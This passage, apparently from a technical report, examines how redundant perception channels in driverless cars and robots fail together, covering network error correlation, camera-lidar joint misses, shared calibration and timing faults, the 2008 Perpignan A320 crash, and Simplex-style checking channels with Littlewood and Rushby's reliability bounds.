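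The figure of 40 hours is also suspect because it allows each sensor a safety-relevant error every 20 hours and assumes that two sensors will almost never make one in the same 50-millisecond measurement cycle. Real errors can last longer, for example while low sun shines into a lens. If each error lasted one second, two of the three independent sensors would be wrong at the same time about 40 times as often as the target allows. Gottschalk and colleagues count failures per kilometre, which is more cautious because two failures count as joint even if they happen several seconds apart.

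Berk and colleagues also say the test drive should include sun, cloud, rain and snow in the proportions the cars will encounter. If most of the driving is in good weather, the sensors will appear more reliable and less correlated than they are.

Berk and colleagues acknowledge that their plan shifts the problem to showing that ρ is low, which will probably take even more testing. Engineers can start without billions of frames by staging scenes that might defeat both channels, such as a person behind wet glass or a mirrored door across the path. If they find a shared failure, the joint failure rate must be at least the frequency of that kind of scene multiplied by the chance that both channels fail in it. A few days of such tests may show that ρ is too high, but they can't show that it is low enough, because the channels may share a weakness that nobody thought to test.

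## Why different channels fail on the same scene

Engineers need to know what makes both channels fail together so they can stage scenes that might defeat them. Glass and mirrors make several kinds of depth camera measure the same wrong distance. Networks trained on the same examples can also fail together, even if their sensors differ. A loose bracket or a careless rinse can spoil readings from several sensors at once without involving a network.

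### Networks that learn the same mistakes

Gottschalk and colleagues measured how often pairs of neural networks fail together. They trained small networks on small images, either handwritten letters from EMNIST or colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10. The two networks in a pair could share or differ in their training images, architecture (the arrangement of layers) and method of setting starting values. The researchers trained each combination ten times and calculated the error correlation ρ on test images.

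With the same architecture, starting values and training images, ρ was 0.71 for letters and 0.73 for photographs. Changing both the architecture and the starting values barely changed ρ, which was then 0.71 and 0.74. Only separate training images made much difference, lowering ρ to about 0.58 and 0.65. The two sets of training images were halves of one collection, so they still contained the same kinds of pictures and labels.

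The networks with separate training images had lower correlations but also made more mistakes, so the lower correlations may not be an improvement. The paper doesn't list the share of images on which both networks were wrong, but the formula for ρ gives it.

| Images | What the two networks share | Each network wrong | ρ | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Everything | 8.8% | 0.71 | 6.5% | 0.8% |
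| Letters | Nothing | 10.4% | 0.58 | 6.5% | 1.1% |
| Photographs | Everything | 27.7% | 0.73 | 22.3% | 7.7% |
| Photographs | Nothing | 33.7% | 0.65 | 25.9% | 11.4% |

Joint failures were as common as before on letters and more common on photographs. The drop in accuracy is puzzling because Gottschalk and colleagues say they trained every network on only half the images to keep the comparison fair. If the networks that shared data actually had more of it, the benefit of separate data is larger than the table shows.

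The table also counts two networks as failing together when they give different wrong answers, and a cross-check would catch some of those cases. It would catch none at the workbench, because whether a hand is in the path is a yes-or-no question, so two wrong answers always match.

Difficult images explain only part of the correlation. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the test images into eight groups by how unsure the two networks were. If difficulty explained all of the correlation, and the networks' uncertainty measured difficulty well, the correlation within each group would be close to zero. In the group where the networks were least sure, ρ was still about 0.25 for networks with separate data. In the groups where they were most confident, it was close to 1, so when one network was wrong, the other nearly always was too. Wrong labels in the test set could produce this pattern, as could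 a letter written so badly that it looks exactly like another. Whatever the cause, checking the networks' confidence would not have revealed their shared mistakes.

The researchers then tried to reduce the correlation by penalising each network during training for favouring a wrong answer that the other had given. A moderate penalty lowered ρ on letters to about 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the pair's combined answer by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%. A very strong penalty pushed ρ below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from over 91% to roughly 72%. Two networks that are each wrong 28% of the time would both be wrong on 7.8% of letters even if their errors were fully independent, which is worse than the 6.5% for the ordinary pair, whose errors were strongly correlated.

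Giving the networks different views worked better. Gottschalk and colleagues used 3D-MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits stored as three-dimensional clouds of points. They turned each digit to five angles and trained five networks, each on flat images from one angle. The average correlation was about 0.24, compared with 0.67 for five networks that saw identical images of letters. The networks with different views each got 18 to 30% of digits wrong, but all five were wrong on only about 3%. The letter networks each got about 9% of letters wrong, and all five were wrong on about 4%. The comparison is rough because digits and letters are different tasks, but it suggests that new evidence about the scene helps more than another network does.

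If the five networks had erred independently at their individual error rates, all five would have been wrong on about 0.09% of digits, roughly a thirtieth of the observed share. The five views also had more in common than a camera and a lidar do, since each was a flat image of the same cloud of points, and a badly written digit was malformed in all of them.

### Camera and lidar detectors on real roads

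In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) counted the objects that two full-size detectors both missed. StreamPETR uses only camera images, and TransFusion-L uses only lidar. They ran both detectors on the validation part of nuScenes, a public collection of labelled driving scenes, and recorded which detectors found each of 187,544 objects.

Both detectors found 37.8% of the objects, only the camera detector found 8.6%, only the lidar detector found 22.4%, and neither found 31.2%. The camera detector missed 53.6% in total and the lidar detector missed 39.8%. If those misses were independent, both detectors would have missed 21.3% of the objects, compared with the 31.2% they did miss. The table gives the same calculation at different distances from the car. Cao and colleagues report the counts but not the correlations.

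| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss if independent | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

The lidar detector found 72% of the objects that the camera detector had missed within 10 m, but only 24% of those beyond 50 m. Distance makes both detectors more likely to miss an object, because a faraway object covers few pixels and reflects few laser pulses. Some of the overall correlation of 0.40 comes from mixing near and far objects, but a correlation remains within every distance band. Occlusion probably accounts for part of that, since a parked van can hide a pedestrian from both a camera and a lidar mounted on the same roof.

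The two detectors have difficulty with different objects. The camera alone found 16.8% of traffic cones and 13.7% of pedestrians, but only 2.9% of trucks. A small object may reflect too few laser pulses for the lidar detector but still cover enough pixels for the camera. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found a similar difference when it compared three camera and three lidar detectors on pedestrians. The camera detectors' results depended more on distance and apparent size, while the lidar detectors' results depended more on the pedestrian's speed and other attributes, with moving pedestrians easier to find. A distant pedestrian who is standing still is therefore hard for both kinds of detector to find.

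The networks cause many of the joint misses, not just the sensors. Cao and colleagues kept the lidar detector and replaced the camera detector with two older ones. The weakest of the three camera detectors found about 13% of the pedestrians that the lidar detector had missed, and StreamPETR found about 27%. All three used the same images, so the evidence for the extra pedestrians was already in them, and later networks may find more.

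These figures describe ordinary misses, which are far more frequent than a safety case allows. If the correlation of 0.16 at close range also held for detectors that missed one object in 10,000, adding the second detector would cut misses to about a sixth. We can't assume that it would hold, because such rare misses may have different causes from ordinary ones.

The number of joint misses also depends on how a miss is defined. A detection counted only if its box, seen from above, overlapped the true box by more than 30% of the area that the two boxes cover together. A pedestrian in a box 60 cm square would therefore count as missed if the detected position was off by about a third of a metre. An emergency brake would still benefit from such a detection, so some of the joint misses are less serious than they sound. However, the count leaves out any object that the human labellers missed too.

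Cao and colleagues did not analyse weather or ghosts, and left radar for later work. Comparable counts of joint errors that include radar are hard to find. This gap matters because radar is the sensor engineers most often expect to keep working when light fails.

### What shared training builds in

StreamPETR and TransFusion-L receive different signals, but they learned from the same nuScenes labels, so some of their joint misses may come from those labels. For example, if the labelling instructions don't cover a person lying in the road, both networks learn to treat one as background. They then miss the person even though the camera and the lidar may each have recorded the person clearly. Having separate teams label the training data for each network helps only if the teams also work from separate instructions.

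Labels are expensive, so engineers often use one network to produce them for another. Gottschalk and colleagues describe this as a possible way to test perception on unlabelled recordings. One or more strong "teacher" networks produce the labels, and a smaller "student" network is trained on them. They suggest comparing the disagreements between teacher and student with their actual errors on a moderate number of human-labelled images. This comparison is essential because the student can learn the teacher's mistakes, and those mistakes will not show up as disagreements.

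Giving the student a different sensor prevents only some of this copying. Suppose the engineers at the workbench use the colour network to label training data for a depth network. The colour network misses hands in blue gloves. In a depth map, a gloved hand looks much like a bare one, so the depth network is trained on many similar shapes labelled "hand" and a few labelled "empty". It will probably learn to report them all as hands.

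Suppose that the colour network misses closed fists. A fist also has a distinctive shape in the depth map, and nearly every fist in the training data is labelled "empty", so the depth network learns to ignore fists even though the depth sensor measures them accurately. A teacher's mistake therefore carries over when the student's sensor can also detect whatever triggers it. A depth camera can't detect colour, but it can detect size, posture and partial occlusion.

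The same thing happens when a sensor supplies the labels. In the earlier study of networks trained on depth maps from different cameras, a network learned a time-of-flight sensor's errors on transparent objects. Developers often use lidar measurements to train camera networks to estimate distance. If the lidar measures the wall behind a glass door, the camera network learns to give the wall's distance for the door. The two will then agree on glass doors, so comparing them won't reveal the error.

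Channels can also share a backbone, the part of a network that turns an image into features. These are numerical descriptions that later layers use to find objects or estimate distances. Training a good backbone takes a lot of data, so developers usually start from one that somebody else has trained. If the backbone gives a grey sleeve and a grey floor nearly the same features, every channel built on it will have more trouble telling them apart, however different the later layers are.

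### Stereo cameras that partly guess

Classical stereo matching needs no training, so it may avoid these problems. However, some of the neural networks that now do the matching also receive depth estimates made from a single image. One image contains no disparity, so these estimates rely on appearance cues such as perspective, shading and the usual sizes of things. A network that has learned these cues well may still estimate that a flat, printed photograph of a corridor has depth.

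*Stereo Anywhere* (2024) presents one such network, which combines ordinary matching between the two views with single-image depth maps from Depth Anything V2, a widely used network that stays unchanged while the stereo part trains. *Generalized Geometry Encoding Volume for Real-time Stereo Matching* (2025) uses features from Depth Anything V2 to strengthen matches where the images alone give weak evidence. It also explains that Depth Anything V2, too, learned from depth labels that a larger network had produced for unlabelled photographs.

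*FoundationStereo* (2025), which supplied the depth maps in the MEgoVista headset study, performs well in many kinds of scene without further training. It probably also builds on Depth Anything V2 features, and an engineer should find out whether it does before using it as an independent check.

Appearance cues make stereo better at measuring distance, especially on surfaces where matching is weak. For a cross-check, though, they have the same drawback as the network that filled gaps in depth maps with plausible guesses. Suppose a grey glove is on a grey bench in poor light. The colour channel's network can't distinguish the two and detects no hand. Classical stereo might leave a hole in the depth map there, but a stereo network with appearance cues may treat glove and bench as one continuous surface and output a smooth bench. Both channels would then indicate a clear path because the glove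 looks like the bench.

If both channels also use Depth Anything V2, they share its weaknesses as well as the difficulties of the visible scene. The data sheet may list only "stereo", without mentioning the model. A rough test of how much a stereo network infers from appearance is to give it the same image for both views. With no disparity, geometry places everything infinitely far away, so any nearby shapes in the depth map must come from appearance. The input is unnatural, so the result would not show how strongly the network relies on appearance in normal use.

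### Faults outside the networks

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature on cameras, lidar and radar and sorts their faults into five categories by cause: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these. The software category covers only the programs inside the sensor, up to the point where the data reaches a perception network, so the scheme excludes the networks' own mistakes.

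Many hardware faults affect one sensor at a time, such as a lidar's laser losing power with age or a camera's pixels dying. Redundancy works well against these faults as long as the sensors don't share parts. Two cameras of the same model and age may wear out at about the same time, and two sensors on one power supply lose power together. One sensor can even damage another. Possenti and colleagues list camera pixels burnt out by strong light, such as a lidar's laser, as one fault.

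Low sun may blind a camera while the radar continues to measure distance, and Possenti and colleagues give this as a case in which the usual assumption of independence holds reasonably well. But they list rain, snow, dust, dirt and condensation as affecting all three sensors. Radar waves pass through fog easily, but a film of water or mud on the cover in front of the antenna weakens them, so bad weather may still make the radar fail. Where engineers mount the sensors therefore matters as much as how the sensors work, because spray from one lorry can coat everything on the front of a car. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) reviews research reporting that deliberate deception can also affect several sensors at once.

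Calibration and software faults are more troublesome because each sensor can seem to be working properly. A camera on a bent bracket still takes sharp pictures, and a lidar whose data arrives late still measures distances accurately. Possenti and colleagues single out both kinds of fault, along with combined faults, as able to defeat redundancy. Identical sensors add to the risk because they run the same firmware and can all fail on the same input.

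Combined faults may escape detection because each fault is mild or looks like something else. For example, a worn lidar scanner in fog produces blind spots that move around and resemble natural gaps in the data. Fog can also interfere with a program that detects calibration drift by comparing the outlines of distant buildings in the camera and lidar data. It hides the buildings, so the drift can grow unnoticed just when the car depends more on the remaining measurements.

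There is little evidence for combined faults. Possenti and colleagues derived their combinations by pairing faults from the other categories, and their review shows what can go wrong but doesn't estimate how often. They also released software that adds 94 kinds of fault to recorded driving data (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar). The software processes each sensor's recording separately and puts at most one fault in a frame, so an engineer who wants to test a cross-check against a common cause has to schedule matching faults in several recordings. The severity settings don't come from measurements of damaged sensors, so the engineer can use the results to rank a system's weaknesses but not to estimate its failure rate.

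### A loose bracket and a late frame

A calibration fault can make two correct measurements appear to disagree. Suppose a car's camera and lidar both detect a person 40 m ahead. To compare their measurements, the software looks up the lidar's distance in the direction where the camera detected the person. This lookup depends on the angle between the two sensors, which the engineers measured when they built the car.

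Months of vibration loosen the camera's bracket, and the camera turns by one degree, but the software still uses the old angle. At 40 m, one degree corresponds to 0.70 m, more than the width of a person. When the software looks up the lidar distance to a person 40 m away, it misses the person and returns the distance to a wall 55 m away. The camera channel reports a person at 40 m, while the lidar appears to report free space up to 55 m.

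Whether the car brakes for the person depends on how it combines the channels. If a report from either channel is enough, it brakes. If both must confirm an obstacle, it ignores the person, even though both sensors detected them. The fault can also confirm a false detection. The camera may report a person where there is only a shadow, and the misdirected lookup may find a lamp post at about the expected distance.

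This drift is easy to overlook in a workshop. At 5 m, one degree of drift shifts the lookup by only 9 cm, so it still lands on a person-sized target. On the road, the false alarms may tempt engineers to widen the tolerance until the alarms stop, but the wider tolerance will also hide real disagreements.

If the camera and lidar share a roof rack and the whole rack turns by a degree, the sensors stay aligned with each other but not with the car. Both then place the person 0.70 m too far to the same side. Their readings agree, but a person in the car's path may appear to be outside it.

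A timing fault can produce the same kind of false agreement. Suppose a car drives at 15 m/s towards a person standing in the road. Its camera and lidar send their data through one computer, which is running 0.4 seconds behind and timestamps each frame when it finishes processing it. Both channels report the person at 40 m, but the car has moved 6 m since the sensors recorded the scene, so the true distance is 34 m. Because the delay affects both readings equally, it cancels out when they are compared, as the shared error c did at the workbench.

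If the camera's frames alone were late, the two distances would differ by 6 m, and the check could raise an alarm. At ten frames a second, a delay of 0.4 seconds is four frames. The software that Possenti and colleagues released can delay camera and lidar data by 0.1 to 0.8 seconds. It can also imitate a camera that has failed and keeps sending its last good picture. If that picture shows an empty road, the camera channel will keep reporting an empty road. Possenti and colleagues recommend checking time stamps and frame sequences for this kind of fault, because comparing the reported scenes may not reveal it.

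Nascimento and colleagues tested how dangerous such errors are if nothing catches them. They simulated 18,356 runs of self-driving cars crossing a junction without traffic lights, and in 9,661 of them they distorted the information that perception passed to the driving software. Angular drift, delay, missed objects, blind regions and phantom objects all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Linear drift reduced the distance between vehicles but did not significantly increase collisions. The study covers a single simulated junction, so the effects may differ in other traffic.

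### Two frozen sensors outvote a working one

An aircraft accident shows how a common cause can defeat a majority vote. On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 of XL Airways Germany took off from Perpignan in southern France as flight 888T, with two pilots and five passengers on board. According to *Information Sheet I* from the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, the flight was meant to check the leased aircraft's systems before the airline returned it to its owner, Air New Zealand.

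The aircraft had three sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The A320's computers normally prevent this by limiting how far the pilots can raise the nose. To get a reliable angle, they compare the three sensors' readings and reject one that differs from the other two.

Before the flight, maintenance workers rinsed the aircraft without properly protecting the angle-of-attack sensors. AIN's *Accident A320 Crew Did Not Notice Jammed AOA Probes* (2010), which summarises the BEA's final report, says that water entered two of them and froze at altitude. Both sensors stuck at similar values. The angle of attack changes little in steady cruise, so at first the frozen readings would have looked normal and agreed with the third sensor's.

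The pilots then slowed the aircraft to test its low-speed protection. This increased the true angle of attack, but only the third sensor registered the change. The computers used the readings from the two frozen sensors because they agreed. For example, if those sensors read 4 degrees and the working one read 12, the computers would use the 4. As *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* explains, the blocked sensors left the protection inoperative, and the crew continued to reduce speed when it did not activate as expected. The aircraft stalled, the crew lost control, and it crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board.

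The vote worked as its designers intended, but two of the three sensors had failed in the same way. Suppose each sensor had a one in 10,000 chance of being stuck on a given flight. If failures were independent, at least two would be stuck on about three flights in 100 million. That calculation didn't apply here, because a single rinse had exposed all three sensors to the same water. In Possenti and colleagues' terms, this was a combined fault, because jamming the sensors took both water in the housings and cold to freeze it.

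The sensors were only part of the explanation. AIN reports that the BEA attributed the accident mainly to the pilots' improvising the test procedures, which left them too busy to notice the jammed sensors. The Flight Safety Foundation adds that the pilots did the low-speed checks at a relatively low altitude and lacked training and experience in this kind of flight. The crew were meant to be the last check on the automatic protection, but they did not know that the sensors it relied on had frozen.

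## Designing a channel whose job is to check

The A320's three angle-of-attack sensors worked the same way, so a single rinse could disable two of them. Engineers can instead design the second channel to differ from the first. The main channel uses neural networks and does everything the machine needs. The checking channel is separate and simpler, and only has to catch the main channel's dangerous errors. In a car, it can apply the brakes even though it couldn't drive across a city.

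The idea comes from control engineering, where it is called the Simplex architecture. Engineers first used it to try out complex new controllers on safety-critical equipment (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025, *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*). A monitor tracks the machine's state and switches from the new controller to a simple, trusted one when the state becomes risky.

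Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, applied this to perception. They looked at investigators' published reports on four fatal crashes of cars under automated control. In three of them, the car did not detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, changes in how the system classified a pedestrian led it to ignore the person. They therefore designed their checker to catch one kind of error, a failure to detect that something is there.

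### From range readings to a stop

In a car with a lidar on its roof, the checking channel should start from the lidar's raw distances. If it starts instead from a depth map that a network has completed, or from a list of objects that the main channel has filtered, that earlier step may already have removed the obstacle the check is meant to catch.

The channel then converts the distances into positions relative to the car and its planned path. It also has to account for when each distance was measured, because the car moves 1.5 m between scans. The time stamps should come from the lidar, not from a computer that both channels share. When a scan is missing or too old, the channel should slow the car, because a missing reading doesn't mean the road is empty.

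Next, the software separates obstacles from the road. Bansal and colleagues use Depth Clustering, a published algorithm based on geometry. A lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, so each direction produces a column of points. Working upwards from the lowest point, the algorithm calculates the slope of the line between each point and the next:

α = atan2(Δz, Δx),

where Δz is the difference in height and Δx the difference in horizontal distance. On a flat road α is 0 degrees, and on an upright surface it is 90. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees from one pair of points to the next, the algorithm treats the upper point as part of an obstacle.

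The channel can now settle a narrow question: is anything solid in the path within stopping distance? At speed v, with a delay L before the brakes act and a deceleration a, that distance is

D = vL + v²/(2a).

At 15 m/s, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², the car travels 4.5 m before it starts braking and 15 m while braking, so it needs 19.5 m to stop. If an obstacle can move, the channel has to account for everywhere the obstacle could reach before the car stops.

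The checking channel does not need to know what an obstacle is. Bansal and colleagues show this by defining the task as reaching a destination while staying out of a set of occupied areas. Only the combined area matters, so labelling its parts "lorry" or "cyclist" does not change the solution. Labels improve the car's driving, for instance by helping it predict what a cyclist will do, but the car can avoid a stationary object without them.

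The channel then compares its obstacles with the main channel's output. The pixel-by-pixel test described for gesture systems treats errors in both directions alike, but here only one direction needs a strict limit. If the main channel places an obstacle too far away, the car may brake too late, whereas placing it too near makes the car brake early. The check can also ignore an obstacle hidden behind another, because the car would have to hit the nearer one first.

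The checking channel brakes only when a collision is possible with an obstacle that the main channel has missed. Once the main channel has detected the obstacle, it controls the response. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps into the road. The checking channel brakes until the main channel detects the deer, then releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer. Swerving or braking hard might cause a worse crash, and the checking channel cannot assess that risk.

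This rule doesn't protect the car when the main channel detects an obstacle but responds badly to it. The robot arm can use a stricter rule and stop for anything in its path, whatever the main channel reports. A car in a queue always has another vehicle within a few metres, so it couldn't move without the comparison against the main channel's report.

### How false alarms add up

The lidar channel makes ten checks a second, or 36,000 an hour. If a new false obstacle appears in one check in 100,000, the channel produces

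36,000 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.36

false alarms an hour, about one every three hours. Suppose the main channel misses a dangerous obstacle once in 10,000 hours. The checker would then brake needlessly 3,600 times for each time it was needed, and its owner would probably switch it off. To brake needlessly only once in 1,000 hours, it would need an error rate of about 3 in 100 million checks.

An obvious remedy is to have the car brake only when the obstacle appears in, say, three scans in a row. If errors in successive scans were independent, the probability of three in a row would be 10⁻¹⁵, and the car would brake needlessly about once every three million years.

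But neighbouring scans are a tenth of a second apart and show nearly the same scene, so they share errors, as similar channels do. If each false obstacle has a 50% chance of persisting into the next scan, a quarter of them last for three scans, and the false alarm rate falls only to 0.09 an hour, or one every 11 hours. If the chance is 90%, as it might be for a cloud of steam over a drain, the rate falls only to 0.29 an hour.

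*TRIM*, the lidar monitor mentioned at the start, offers some evidence that extra frames add little. It uses a lidar detector's internal activity to predict whether the detector has missed something. With the alarm threshold set to catch 95% of the frames with a miss, one version raised false alarms on 82.6% of the frames without a miss when it used a single frame, and on 77.4% when it used eight frames spanning 3.5 seconds.

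Persistence also takes time. Waiting for two more scans adds 0.2 seconds, during which the car travels another 3 m. The stopping distance rises from 19.5 m to 22.5 m, so the lidar has to detect obstacles reliably at that range.

Under Bansal and colleagues' decision rule, the car brakes without waiting and releases the brakes if the obstacle is gone at the next update. A ghost that lasts for one scan then makes the car brake for a tenth of a second, which slows it by 0.75 m/s. This is uncomfortable but seldom dangerous, whereas a ghost that lasts for seconds can bring the car to a halt under either rule. A designer could also combine the two rules, easing off the accelerator at the first detection and braking hard at the third.

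### A channel that might be perfect

When two complex channels check each other, engineers have to know how often both channels fail together, and measuring this can take an enormous amount of data. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a way to avoid this problem when one channel is very simple.

Their example is Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor with two protection systems, either of which can shut it down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it also tests its own hardware. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much software had no faults, so it was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. (The 2001 paper by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini gives a stricter figure of one in 10,000, so the two papers may describe different stages of the assessment.) The secondary system is hard-wired,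 does much less and does not depend on software. It is simple enough that its designers might have claimed it had no design faults.

Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs. They leave out worn or broken hardware, which engineers can estimate separately. No one can be certain that a channel is perfect, but an assessor can give a probability p_B that it is not. Let p_A be the probability that the main channel fails on a given demand. The system fails only if both channels fail, and a perfect channel never does, so

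P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B.

The inequality comes from a pessimistic assumption that an imperfect channel B fails every time A does. The probabilities can be multiplied because B's perfection does not vary from one demand to the next, whereas a difficult demand can make two ordinary channels fail together. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, explain this with two urns. One holds all the demands that might arise, with black balls for those on which A fails. The other holds all the programs that B's developers might have written, with black balls for the imperfect ones. The draw from one urn does not affect the draw from the other.

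In effect, p_B replaces the error correlation ρ. Engineers can estimate ρ only from rare failures, but they can judge p_B by inspecting B, testing it and proving mathematically that its program meets its specification.

Assessors do not know either probability exactly, and a doubt about one may extend to the other. If A fails in testing because the engineers misunderstood the requirements, B may rest on the same misunderstanding. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for causes common to both channels:

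P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B.

The suggested values are C = 10⁻⁵, p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², which give a total of about 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands. Half of that comes from C. If both channels were good enough to justify 10⁻⁴, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. British nuclear assessors recommend claiming no less than 10⁻⁵ for common causes, so improving the channels further would barely lower the total that can be claimed. For a car, C has to cover failures caused by a shared roof rack, clock or power supply.

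The value of p_B is the weakest part of the calculation. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for carefully verified software, but they acknowledge that nobody has experience of assessing such a number. p_B also describes the design, which the whole fleet shares. If p_B is 1%, there is a 1% chance that every car has the same faulty checker and a 99% chance that none does. The failure rate averaged over these two possibilities looks reassuring, but the fleet's actual rate will be higher if the checker is faulty and lower if it isn't.

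Testing cannot settle the matter, because a perfect channel and one that fails once in a billion demands both pass every practical test. Zhao and colleagues relax the requirement to "quasi-perfection", meaning that B's failure probability is below some tiny limit ε. The bound becomes

P(system fails) ≤ ε(1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B,

where p_B is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect. For a reactor with two demands a year over 50 years, an ε of about 10⁻⁴ gives a 99% chance that B never fails. A fleet of a million cars, each needing its checker once a year for ten years, faces ten million demands, so the same assurance requires an ε of about 10⁻⁹.

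Zhao and colleagues also explain that one demand in a reactor is the whole episode from the departure from safe operation to the shutdown, not one cycle of the control program. For the robot arm, one demand is likewise one hand entering the path, even if the hand stays there for 50 checks. Counting each check as a separate test would make the evidence look 50 times as strong as it is.

### When the checker steps in needlessly

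A checking channel reduces one kind of failure and introduces another, because it can stop a machine that was working properly. Littlewood and Rushby include both in a formula for the risk per hour:

risk ≤ c₁(M₁ + F_A × P₁) + c₂(M₂ + F_B × P₂).

The first half covers dangerous failures that the checker misses. Here c₁ is the cost of one such failure, M₁ is the rate at which parts shared by the channels cause them, F_A is the main channel's failure rate, and P₁ is the probability that the checker is imperfect at catching failures. The second half covers needless interventions. Here c₂ is the cost of one intervention, M₂ is the rate at which shared parts cause them, P₂ is the probability that the checker is imperfect at avoiding them, and F_B is the rate at which it makes them if it is imperfect in this way.

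The first half needs only a modest claim. With P₁ = 10⁻³, a main channel that fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours causes an unchecked failure once in ten million hours, leaving aside failures with shared causes. The second half is harder because the main channel does nothing to prevent a needless stop. If such a stop has serious consequences, P₂ may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶, unless testing shows that F_B is small.

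A lidar checker can't meet that requirement. If it sometimes registers steam as an obstacle, it is certainly imperfect, so P₂ is 1 and the rate of needless stops equals its false-alarm rate, such as the 0.36 an hour calculated earlier. The bound helps only with misses, so designers have to reduce ghosts by ordinary means or make them harmless.

Littlewood and Rushby describe what happened on American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, on 12 May 1997. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as implausible, and therefore as a sign that a data connection had failed. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the cockpit displays while the pilots were trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified, but a high roll rate was a poor sign of the fault it was meant to detect.

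Suppressing false alarms can be just as dangerous. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps. Both had known faults, and the one rated healthier could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system used its output only if both computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to avoid false alarms, but it made the independent warning depend on the health of the system it was supposed to check. A car has the same weakness if its checker may brake only when the main channel reports low confidence.

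### What a sensor can be perfect at

The secondary system at Sizewell B responds to well-understood conditions inside a reactor, whereas a depth sensor has to handle whatever appears in front of it. A camera that cannot see glass is certainly imperfect for demands involving glass, so for those demands p_B is 1 and the bound is just p_A. Proving the camera's program correct doesn't help, because the program never receives a reading from the glass. Littlewood and Rushby say that the match between a monitored property and the real event varies from one demand to another, so engineers should measure it as reliability and not include it in a claim of perfection.

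The claim can still hold under stated conditions. Let u be the share of demands outside those conditions and m the chance that the main channel fails on one of them. Then, leaving aside common causes,

P(system fails) ≤ u × m + p_A × p_B.

Suppose one obstacle in 10,000 is glass and the main channel misses half of them. With p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², glass contributes 5 × 10⁻⁵ and everything else 10⁻⁵. Making the checker's program ten times more trustworthy would reduce the total only from 6 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.1 × 10⁻⁵. Removing the glass door from the robot's work area, or adding a sensor that detects it, would reduce the total far more.

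*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), an earlier paper by Bansal's group, sets out such conditions for a lidar. Every beam that hits something solid has to return a strong enough signal from the first surface it meets. This rules out fog, smoke, dust and rain, as well as extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces. The obstacle has to be too wide to fit between neighbouring beams, which for the paper's lidar means roughly 18 cm at 75 m. At least one beam also has to reach the ground in front of the obstacle. From a roof 2.2 m high, the lowest beam lands 6.7 m away, so other sensors have to cover anything closer.

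Under these conditions, the paper proves that the algorithm detects certain obstacles. Suppose two neighbouring beams in a column hit an upright obstacle. The slope from the last ground point to the first obstacle point is some angle α between 0 and 90 degrees, and the slope between the two obstacle points is 90 degrees. The slope changes first by α and then by 90 − α. These changes add up to 90 degrees, so at least one is 45 degrees or more, well above the threshold of 10, and the algorithm cannot classify both points as road.

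Whether two beams hit an obstacle depends on its height and distance. The paper draws a straight line above which detection is certain:

y ≥ ax + b,

where y is the obstacle's height, x its distance, and a and b depend on the lidar. Before this simplification, the calculated minimum height was under 0.5 m everywhere within 75 m. A standing child is well above that, but a person lying in the road may not be. The proof makes this limit visible before anyone drives the car, which no test of a neural network can do. A person can also check the rule with a tape measure. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the same approach to air taxis, again with guaranteed detection when two consecutive lidar points return from an obstacle.

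### Tests of geometric checkers

*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* tests the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes, picked at random from recordings by Waymo, a developer of driverless cars. The scenes contained 98,224 labelled obstacles, of which 7,565 were far enough away for the roof lidar and posed a risk of collision. An obstacle counted as detected if it appeared no more than 10 cm plus 5% of its distance too far away and the detection covered at least 75% of its width as seen from the car.

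The algorithm met this standard for 7,402 obstacles. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and decided that none was a real miss. In 153 cases the labelled box was too large or in the wrong place, and in the other ten the algorithm had split one vehicle in two. All ten involved the same vehicle in consecutive frames, a small example of how errors cluster in time.

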